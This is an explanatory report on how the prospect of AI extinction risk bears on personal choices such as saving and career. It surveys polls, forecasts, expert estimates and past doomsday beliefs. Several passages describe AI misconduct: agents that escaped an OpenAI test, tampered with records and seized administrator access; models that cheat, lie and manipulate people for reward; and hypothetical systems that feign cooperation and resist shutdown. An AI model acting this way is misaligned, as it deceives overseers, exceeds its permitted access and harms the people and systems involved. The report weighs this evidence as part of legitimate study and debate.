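# Should the prospect of advanced AI change how people live now?

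## What is being asked, and why are so many people asking it now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required a human mind, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Some of the researchers who build it think more advanced versions could kill everyone, possibly within a decade. Since September 2026, their worry has been a common topic in the news and in conversation. People who think the researchers might be right have reason to wonder whether to keep paying into a pension, start a long degree or have a child. They may also wonder how frightened to be, and whether the things people work for still matter.

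In this report, extinction risk means the chance that all human beings die because of advanced AI, unless otherwise stated. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could transform society without being superintelligent or killing anyone.

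### The case for extinction risk, and its doubters

The argument is older than the AI systems that now worry people. More than a decade ago Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that AI would eventually far surpass its makers and keep improving itself in a feedback loop, and that it would have no reason to protect human welfare if its goals left that out. In his best-known illustration, which a column in The Irish Times retold after the September warnings, a stationery company tells a superintelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible. The system turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips and the machinery for making them. Bostrom meant the story to be absurd, but it illustrates how a very capable system could cause a disaster without malice if its goal omitted something people care about.

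Modern AI doesn't quite fit the story, because nobody types a goal into it. Developers train a system by rewarding outputs that score well, and the system may end up pursuing what they want only in the situations they tested. Researchers call the work of preventing this mismatch "alignment". The argument then goes that a capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to acquire money and computing power and to resist shutdown, because all three help with almost any aim. If it were also better than its overseers at hacking and planning, they might not notice in time, or might be unable to stop it.

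Misuse is a separate danger, because even an obedient AI system could help someone design a pathogen. The Irish Times column mentions numerous attempts to use Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, to produce biological weapons. A biological attack could kill enormous numbers of people, though killing everyone would be much harder.

Mark O'Connell, who wrote the column, spent months among Bostrom's circle for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017). He did not believe the argument then and does not now. He thinks talk of apocalypse feeds a hype cycle that helps AI companies raise money, since a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like one that could make its investors very rich. He sees the paper clip machine as a fair metaphor for companies that treat human lives as raw material for profit. His suspicion is about why executives talk as they do, but it doesn't refute any step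 of the argument. Stronger objections would be that training may never produce a system that pursues one aim for years against opposition, or that progress may be slow enough for people to find and fix faults as they appear. Much of the disagreement is about these two points, and neither expert surveys nor forecasting tournaments have settled it.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

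The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon answered suspicions of a publicity stunt by noting that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his. He also said that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared that companies would cut corners later, as competition intensified.

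Coxon's resignation might have faded from attention within days if Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had not publicly replied that Coxon was correct. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and admitting that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's figure was about 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed with it.

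Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models pose no extinction threat. They fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years also leaves a 90% chance of avoiding it in that time. Unless "more than 10%" means a far larger number, the people giving the warning expect that someone who is thirty today will probably reach forty.

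Other news made the warning easier to believe. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Then Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). President Trump dismissed the fears, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. By 15 September, fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged within a week, Brumfiel (2026) told American radio listeners in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*.

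### How many people share the worry

The most quoted number from that month is 63%, which comes from a survey that Politico, an American news outlet, commissioned from the London firm Public First and published on 16 September. Reports word the result differently. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's line that this share of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes another Politico sentence, in which the same people see "a real possibility" of it. The Express Tribune rounds the figure up to two-thirds.

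All of these come from one set of graded answers. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% of respondents called the outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, but the total falls to 37% without the "moderate" group, which is the largest and chose the mildest of the three answers. "Moderate" also has no agreed size, so one respondent may mean one chance in a hundred and another one in three.

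Public First also asked the question in five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% of people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain saw at least a moderate risk. An average of 12% across the six countries thought humanity's destruction was almost certain, so Americans were unusually pessimistic.

Other pollsters worded their questions differently. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the lowest from a survey by the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News asked about harm rather than extinction. The polling company YouGov has a question dating from 2023.

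| Pollster | Date and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023; 20,810 US adults | How concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, for The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
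| Public First, for Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain; 37% at least significant; 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News, with YouGov | 16 to 18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do; even more worry about people using AI to harm others |
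| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the gap between the 27% and the 73% probably comes from the wording of the questions. Jain's respondents counted toward the 27% only if they called extinction likely, whereas Quinnipiac's counted toward the 73% if they were even somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. Nobody can say exactly how much of the gap the wording explains, because the samples differ and there was a summer of bad news between the two polls.

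The word "concerned" is itself ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum post about AI polling, pointed out that YouGov's question can be read as including the respondent's own estimate of the odds. On another reading, someone who puts the odds at one in a million could truthfully answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible. Concern and perceived likelihood differed in a second YouGov survey from April 2023, of 1,000 citizens, where 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about it.

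People in that survey were also more likely to express concern about one specific cause of human extinction than about extinction in general. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When it asked about nuclear weapons as a cause, 66% were concerned. AI ranked fifth among the nine causes people were concerned about, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. However, concern about AI stayed at 46% when YouGov reordered its questions and let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity.

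For anyone with a decision to make, the most serious gap is that none of the September questions, as published, includes a time frame. In April 2023 YouGov did ask about extinction from any cause over several periods, and 51% thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, compared with 18% within ten. Decisions about a pension or a degree depend on something like the ten-year answer.

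YouGov's comparison with 2023 offers the best evidence of a longer-term shift in opinion. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Despair is equally common on both sides in the Politico figures. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks those figures down by 2024 vote, and 17% of each side chose "almost certain".

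Public opinion of AI hardly changed during the weeks of the warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be sampling error with 1,277 respondents. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. The public seems to have been uneasy before the warnings. Before September, at least, that unease rarely made AI one of people's top concerns. A quarter of the voters in Jain's survey thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two issues.

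### An old fear with a nearer date

In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), Émile Torres, who has written a book on the idea of human extinction, places the present alarm in a longer history. Torres uses "existential mood" to mean what people in a given period take for granted about human extinction: whether it can happen, how probable it is, how soon and by what means it could happen, and whether it is bound to happen eventually.

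For most of Western history, on this account, almost everyone thought humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes expected all humans to disappear, but as part of a cycle that would bring them back. Christianity, widespread from the fourth and fifth centuries, made even a temporary disappearance nearly unthinkable, because human souls were immortal and God's plan required people at the end of time. Writers began to picture a world without people only as religious belief declined in the nineteenth century, as Byron did in his poem "Darkness" (1816) and Mary Shelley in her novel *The Last Man* (1826). In the early 1850s, physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and realized it implied that Earth would one day be too cold for life. In 1903 the philosopher Bertrand Russell lamented that all human achievement must end up under the debris of a ruined universe.

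Torres draws on poets, physicists and philosophers, so the history is better evidence of what educated people could think than of what most people felt. It still shows what is unusual now. Russell's catastrophe was certain, natural and very remote. Nobody could prevent it, and it had no bearing on anyone's savings. Nuclear weapons later meant that humans could cause the end, possibly within their own lifetimes. The same is true of Coxon's catastrophe, but the people who might cause it also say that they might, and they continue the work.

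### Three questions, and a milder prospect

The distant ending Russell described posed a puzzle about meaning, but people could do nothing about it. A near and uncertain ending also raises practical questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

What a person should do differently depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it would come, and whether anything the person does would change the odds. What a person should feel also depends on the size of the danger, but the effect of the feeling matters too. Fear can be warranted and still wear a person down, in some cases to the point of clinical anxiety. Whether life keeps its point depends least on the size or likelihood of the danger, since Russell's readers could ask that question with no danger in sight. The answers to these three questions can differ, so someone might keep up the pension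 payments, feel afraid on bad nights, and see no less point than before in teaching a child to read.

Nearly every survey also covers a milder prospect than extinction, in which AI upends work and society but people survive. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that people in the six-country survey were also more likely to believe that AI will destroy jobs than that it will create them. In an October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to make protecting workers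 a priority. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI went.

For a driver in that position, the two prospects call for opposite choices. Money saved in 2027 is useless if everyone dies in 2033, but it can support a household through years without a wage if driverless trucks take over the interstate that year. Yet people seldom keep the two prospects apart. CBS News found that those who expect AI to take jobs are gloomier about it in other respects too. A person who feels that there is no future worth saving for may therefore, on reflection, be worried mainly about work, and savings are one of the better ways to prepare for losing a job.

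## How far can anyone know how large the danger is?

A truck driver can estimate his chance of crashing next year from how often other drivers crashed last year. No such record exists for human extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened, and if it ever does, nobody will be left to correct the estimate. Extinction by AI is therefore a hard-to-test threat, a danger whose size people cannot check by experience.

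Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, described a scenario, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, in which an AI system cooperates until something weakens its developers' control. Training favours systems that seem good at their task. A system with some other aim would have reason to seem good too, because its developers would then keep it running and trust it with more. If this is right, people would see years of helpful behaviour before a catastrophe. They would see the same if AI were safe, so that behaviour gives no reason to prefer either theory.

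### Could anything count against the theory?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the warnings fail a basic test of science. She argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, or the argument becomes a religious one. The same report contrasts the warnings with SpaceX's plan to put people on Mars, where anyone can ask whether the company has a lander yet.

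Some of this complaint is about vagueness. Coxon, whose resignation set off the September alarm, admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. But Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggested that an AI system might make new organisms in an automated laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thought it could trick a person into building a virus and releasing it. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that the sequence, the temperature and the order of steps must all be right, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. This is an ordinary scientific dispute, which experiments on how much AI helps in a laboratory can help resolve. Soares's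 side can add that a beginner may expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him, though people know this about chess because they have watched it happen many times.

Khlaaf's complaint is harder to answer if it means that no observation could refute the claim. Putting a date on the prediction helps only a little. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely, one under which the chance of extinction within ten years is 10% and another under which it is almost zero. The chance of surviving the decade is then 90% under the first theory and nearly 100% under the second, so ten years of survival should lower the person's confidence in the first theory only from 50% to about 47%.

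The better reply is that several parts of the argument can be tested on systems that already exist. If the people who worry are right, training by reward would produce systems that pursue the reward instead of what their developers meant. These systems would sometimes deceive people to get the reward and sometimes break out of the limits set for them, and these habits would be hard to train away. Developers could have looked for all this behavior and found none of it.

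According to the introduction to Christiano's November 2026 lectures, published as Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), training now produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. The best-known example is the summer's escape from an OpenAI test, which involved some 700 agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's account, in which the agents were trying to get a good mark in a computer security test. They tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to the system running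 the evaluation.

This evidence supports the middle of the argument much better than the end. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano himself told reporters such incidents had caused "very small-scale harms". The agents did not treat people as obstacles or show any ambition to take over. A more mundane explanation also fits what happened, which is that software built to maximise a score will find loopholes, and OpenAI had left some open. Nobody has tested whether a system would hold a lasting aim against human opposition, or whether it would win, and nobody can run that experiment safely.

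Sceptics make testable predictions as well. In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They decline to give probabilities but make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute their view, because they distinguish better methods from useful products and from widespread adoption. It is evidence against the view that the systems themselves would improve slowly. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the share of roughly ten-hour freelance tasks that AI completes acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

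Outsiders can check only some of this. Three researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks inside Anthropic studying private data on how fast its research was speeding up. Christiano said their conclusion was similar to his, but they could not publish the results.

### The estimates, and how people arrived at them

Researchers have no past cases to count, so they collect judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has put the most work into this. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that they worked in teams and competed for money, and that the organisers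 expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to bring the two groups' views closer together.

The two groups' estimates still differed. In the results that Hadshar summarised with the institute, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, the figures were 3% among experts and under 1% among superforecasters, according to Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*.

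The Forecasting Research Institute has since been able to check some of the participants' other answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes were known. Both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too hopeful about green technology. Accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI would be by 2100, so these results don't show that the more worried group deserves more trust. Forecasters may have improved since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast for 2025 close on most tests, with one clear underestimate.

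The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round that ended on 10 June 2026, which asked how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of all people within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The panel's overall figures, reported in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, fall between these. The panel answered before the July revelations about OpenAI's agents, so its medians may already be out of date.

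Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people but require less of each. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of a further round, held in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had doubled from 5% to 10%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Only 10% of invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

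Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply to the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, tested this on the 2023 answers. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%, so activists can't have produced the result. But this also means that many of the answers behind the headline figure came from people with no special knowledge of the question. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. In the 2024 round, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they said 2098.

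Christiano's warning is one person's judgement, but few people know the field better. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even an American president could not stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, though not necessarily everyone. He gave no figure for the risk he expects, saying there is no model to calculate it and no set of similar cases to compare it with. He said the odds would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he hopes for much better because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

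| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any date | 5% |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any date | 10% |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel (Insider.gr) | May to June 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity or more | 0.1% by 2030; 2.4% by 2100 |
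| Experts on the institute's panel (Insider.gr) | May to June 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity or more | 0.3% by 2030; 5% by 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (Los Angeles Times) | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano (Infobae) | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year; 15% within three |

The estimates cover such different periods that they are easier to compare as hazard rates, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. The 5% by 2100 from the panel's experts is about 0.07% a year, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1%, and Christiano's 15% in three years is about 5%. The highest rate is more than seventy times the lowest. Some of the difference arises because the estimates are of different events. One is a loss of control, which need not kill anyone, and another is a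 catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. But this doesn't explain why Hubinger's rate is about fifteen times that of the panel's experts, since his event is the worst of the three.

Loose definitions can make risk estimates look more alarming than they are. In an MIT study reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030, but a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic. Individual estimates also vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts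 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

### Why argument moved people so little

Participants in the 2022 tournament argued for months and hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a smaller group. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes how 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI tried to find out why in April and May 2023. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. According to the institute's full report, one of the best cruxes they found, if it were resolved by 2030, would close only about 5% of a gap of 22.7 percentage points, or roughly one point.

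An article from the news site Vox, quoted by Ethical Psychology, points out that ignorance of the other side's case can't be the explanation. The participants had massive exposure to new information and opposing views but didn't change their minds much.

Arithmetic explains some of this. Take a sceptic who puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 0.5% and a worrier who puts it at 25%. Both see a finding that they agree is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Each should double their odds, which takes the sceptic to about 1% and the worrier to 40%. The gap between them grows from 24.5 points to 39, even though they agree about the evidence. To bring them together, a finding would have to be far more likely on one view than on the other, and a theory that allows for calm until the end gives little reason to expect many such findings before it is too late.

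People base their starting points on broad expectations about how the world works. On the institute's 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress means more risk. But some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not. Whether a person expects this depends on political opinions formed over a lifetime, which two months of discussing AI will not overturn.

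The same problem appears when people break the argument into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step and multiplied them, as *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* recounts. His result was above 10%, and reviewers who used his method got different results. Small differences at each step compound, so someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance gets 26%, while someone who gives each 50% gets less than 2%.

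### All the earlier predictions failed

Many people distrust the warnings simply because others have predicted the end many times and have always been wrong. This is called taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out rather than by its own details. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* takes this view based on its author's own memories. The author practised hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then heard about nuclear winter, then about a climate apocalypse whose date kept moving. The experience left the author sceptical of AI doom, though not willing to dismiss it.

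Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but nobody would be alive to look back if one had come true. This record would look the same whether the warnings were all baseless or humanity had survived several real dangers by luck. Similarly, all war veterans survived their war, but nobody concludes from this that the war was safe. Some of the warnings also weren't failed predictions, because they were conditional. For example, scientists said that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter, and there was no nuclear war.

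But the false alarms do show that someone's sincere expectation of the end is weak evidence for it, so listeners should look at the reasons behind it. Suppose people would announce the end in nine out of ten cases where the danger was real, and in five out of ten where it wasn't. An announcement would then multiply the odds of real danger by only 1.8. The long history of doomsday dates suggests that the rate of false announcements is high, since people don't need a real danger to become convinced of one. Some believers have kept their conviction even after the date passed.

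People can check warnings of smaller disasters because they would survive to see whether the warnings were right. Experts on the institute's panel put the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050 at 62%, and the panel's superforecasters put it at 70%. If such an event happens by then, both groups see a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031.

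The outside view also depends on which past cases count as similar. Predictions of AI catastrophe resemble failed prophecies of the end of the world, but doubts about AI have a failed precedent too, the prediction that no machine would soon win a mathematics gold medal. The outside view gives good reason to start with a low probability of catastrophe. It can't justify a probability near zero, because it gives no way to tell which of these histories the present case belongs to.

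### What a non-expert can do

The Point's *Dispatches from the present* describes a call its writer made in early 2023 to a friend who had left medicine to work on pandemics and AI. The friend put the chance of extinction within a decade at about 10% and was considering not saving for retirement. The writer disliked much about the people who worry about AI, but suspected that this dislike was partly wishful thinking. Because the friend knew the field and had often been right before, the writer decided to believe in a higher risk.

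That was reasonable, but the friend had based the 10% partly on conversations with AI researchers, so someone who hears the friend and then the researchers has not heard two independent opinions. People who work on a danger, or go to hear about it, also tend to be those who already feared it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard had a median estimate of around 50% before the event.

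Experts disagree too much about the danger for a non-expert to defer to the majority, as one usually can. Hanania makes this point in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* about the December 2024 survey, in which a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. It also isn't clear who the experts are. AI researchers know the systems and superforecasters know how to avoid overconfidence, but nobody has experience of extinction. It is more honest to give a range than a single number. For the next ten years, a range from under 1% to about 15% would include both the panel's medians and Hubinger's warning.

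People on every side have motives that are a reason to check their claims more carefully. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments help AI companies recruit. Infobae reports a remark by the technology site Gizmodo that some safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Companies also have an interest in playing the danger down, since frightened voters may ask for regulation, and most people would like the warnings to be false.

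A low estimate of the danger can also mislead because, as one comment on Hanania's article points out, optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will step in. The institute's panel gave even odds that the US, Britain or the European Union would block the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If people take a low estimate as proof that nobody needs to act, governments may be less likely to step in, and the danger may then be greater than estimated.

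Some people object that if extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an unimaginable reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but a person who simply multiplies the reward by its probability will hand over the wallet if the reward is large enough. That reasoning goes wrong somewhere, and the case for concern about AI would have the same flaw if it rested on a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

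The objection is weaker against estimates of several per cent, because a 5% chance of dying would matter to someone who cared about nobody else. Even the panel's lowest figure, a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, gives each person at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being killed. People wear seat belts against risks of about that size. The objection is strong only for someone with good reason to believe that the true chance is thousands of times smaller.

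Uncertainty about the risk matters for a personal decision only if estimates within the range would lead to different choices. If the risk stays constant, which is a simplification because Christiano and others expect it to rise, 0.07% a year adds up to little more than 0.1% over a two-year course, and 1% a year adds up to about 2%. Hardly anyone would turn down the course at one figure and accept it at the other. Over forty years of pension payments, the same rates add up to about 3% and about 33%, so a better estimate would be worth having for that decision.

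## How have people behaved when they expected catastrophe?

People can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity without giving anything up. Those who leave a pension scheme or a career because of that fear probably mean what they say, since they stand to lose a great deal if the forecast is wrong. Since the Cold War, economists and psychologists have looked for such sacrifices among households that feared nuclear war and religious groups that named a date for the end of the world. They have much less evidence about people who fear AI.

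### Nuclear fear and saving

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that 52% of Americans told Gallup at the end of 1983 that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the share had dropped to 29%. A 50% chance over ten years is a hazard rate of nearly 7% a year, higher than Paul Christiano's estimate for AI. Many respondents presumably expected to survive such a war. Still, half the country said they held a belief that should have made saving for old age look doubtful, and daily life went on much as before. Psychologists at the time noticed that people's beliefs, feelings and actions, which roughly agree on most subjects, often did not match when it came to nuclear war.

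Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan, suspected that fear of nuclear war led people to save less. Saving means giving up something now to have something later, and a threat of war makes that later benefit less certain. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Slemrod took a standard equation for predicting how much Americans save and added a measure of how threatening the world seemed. One of his measures was the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets closer to midnight when it judges catastrophe to be nearer. Saving tended to be lower when the threat was greater. When Slemrod later compared countries, he found less saving where more people feared war.

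These comparisons can't show much on their own. The clock's hands moved only about a dozen times between 1947 and the mid-1980s, and not at all during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Inflation, taxes, state pensions and the age of the population also changed over those years, and they differ between countries. The 1980s also fit the theory poorly. Fear of war fell by almost half after 1983, which should have led Americans to save more, but households saved a smaller share of their income at the end of the decade than at the beginning.

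Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems, because people who answer a survey in the same month face the same interest rates and the same news. Slemrod and Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Respondents who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, as opposed to drawing down their savings. Their saving had also fallen relative to other people's, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. The relationship was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to produce it, and it remained after Russett and Slemrod allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences between people.

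A statistically significant effect can still be small, though, and some trait the surveys didn't measure may have caused both the fear and the low saving. Impatient people, for instance, save less and may also be more likely to say that disaster is coming. Some people with no savings may use the threat of war as an excuse for not saving. The October survey followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the start of an American recession, which gave people reasons to worry about war and money at the same time. Even this study relied on what people said about their own saving, in telephone interviews. Fear of war probably lowered saving somewhat, but nothing suggests that the frightened half of the country stopped saving.

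People who write about AI sometimes say that analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on American nuclear strategy in the 1950s, chose not to pay into their pensions because they did not expect to live long enough to collect them. This story rests on recollection and retelling. Some analysts may well have done this, but no good source, such as pension records, shows how many did or whether young employees elsewhere saved more than they did.

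### Five dollars now, or more after the end of the world

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, calculated from the Bible that God would take the faithful up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and then destroy the world. Some of his listeners left their jobs or spent their savings. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker, spent about $140,000 on advertisements warning New Yorkers.

Because Camping's prediction had a date, it allowed a test that would not have worked for nuclear war. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered his followers a choice between $5 at once and a payment four weeks later, after the predicted day of judgement. They varied the later payment, up to $500, to find the amount at which each person would rather wait. They offered the same choices to Seventh-day Adventists, who also await the second coming of Christ but set no date for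 it.

The amount at which someone switches to waiting shows how sure they are. If a person thinks the world will end before the later payment with probability p, a later payment of X dollars is worth (1 − p) × X to them, because money is useless after the end. They should wait only if this is more than the $5 on offer now. Someone who puts p at 50% should wait for anything over $10, and someone who puts it at 90% for anything over $50. To turn down $500, a person must be more than 99% sure. Four weeks is too short for ordinary impatience to change these figures much.

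Nearly all of Camping's followers turned down the $500. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a few extra dollars, so distrust of the researchers or a need for quick cash can't easily explain why the two groups differed.

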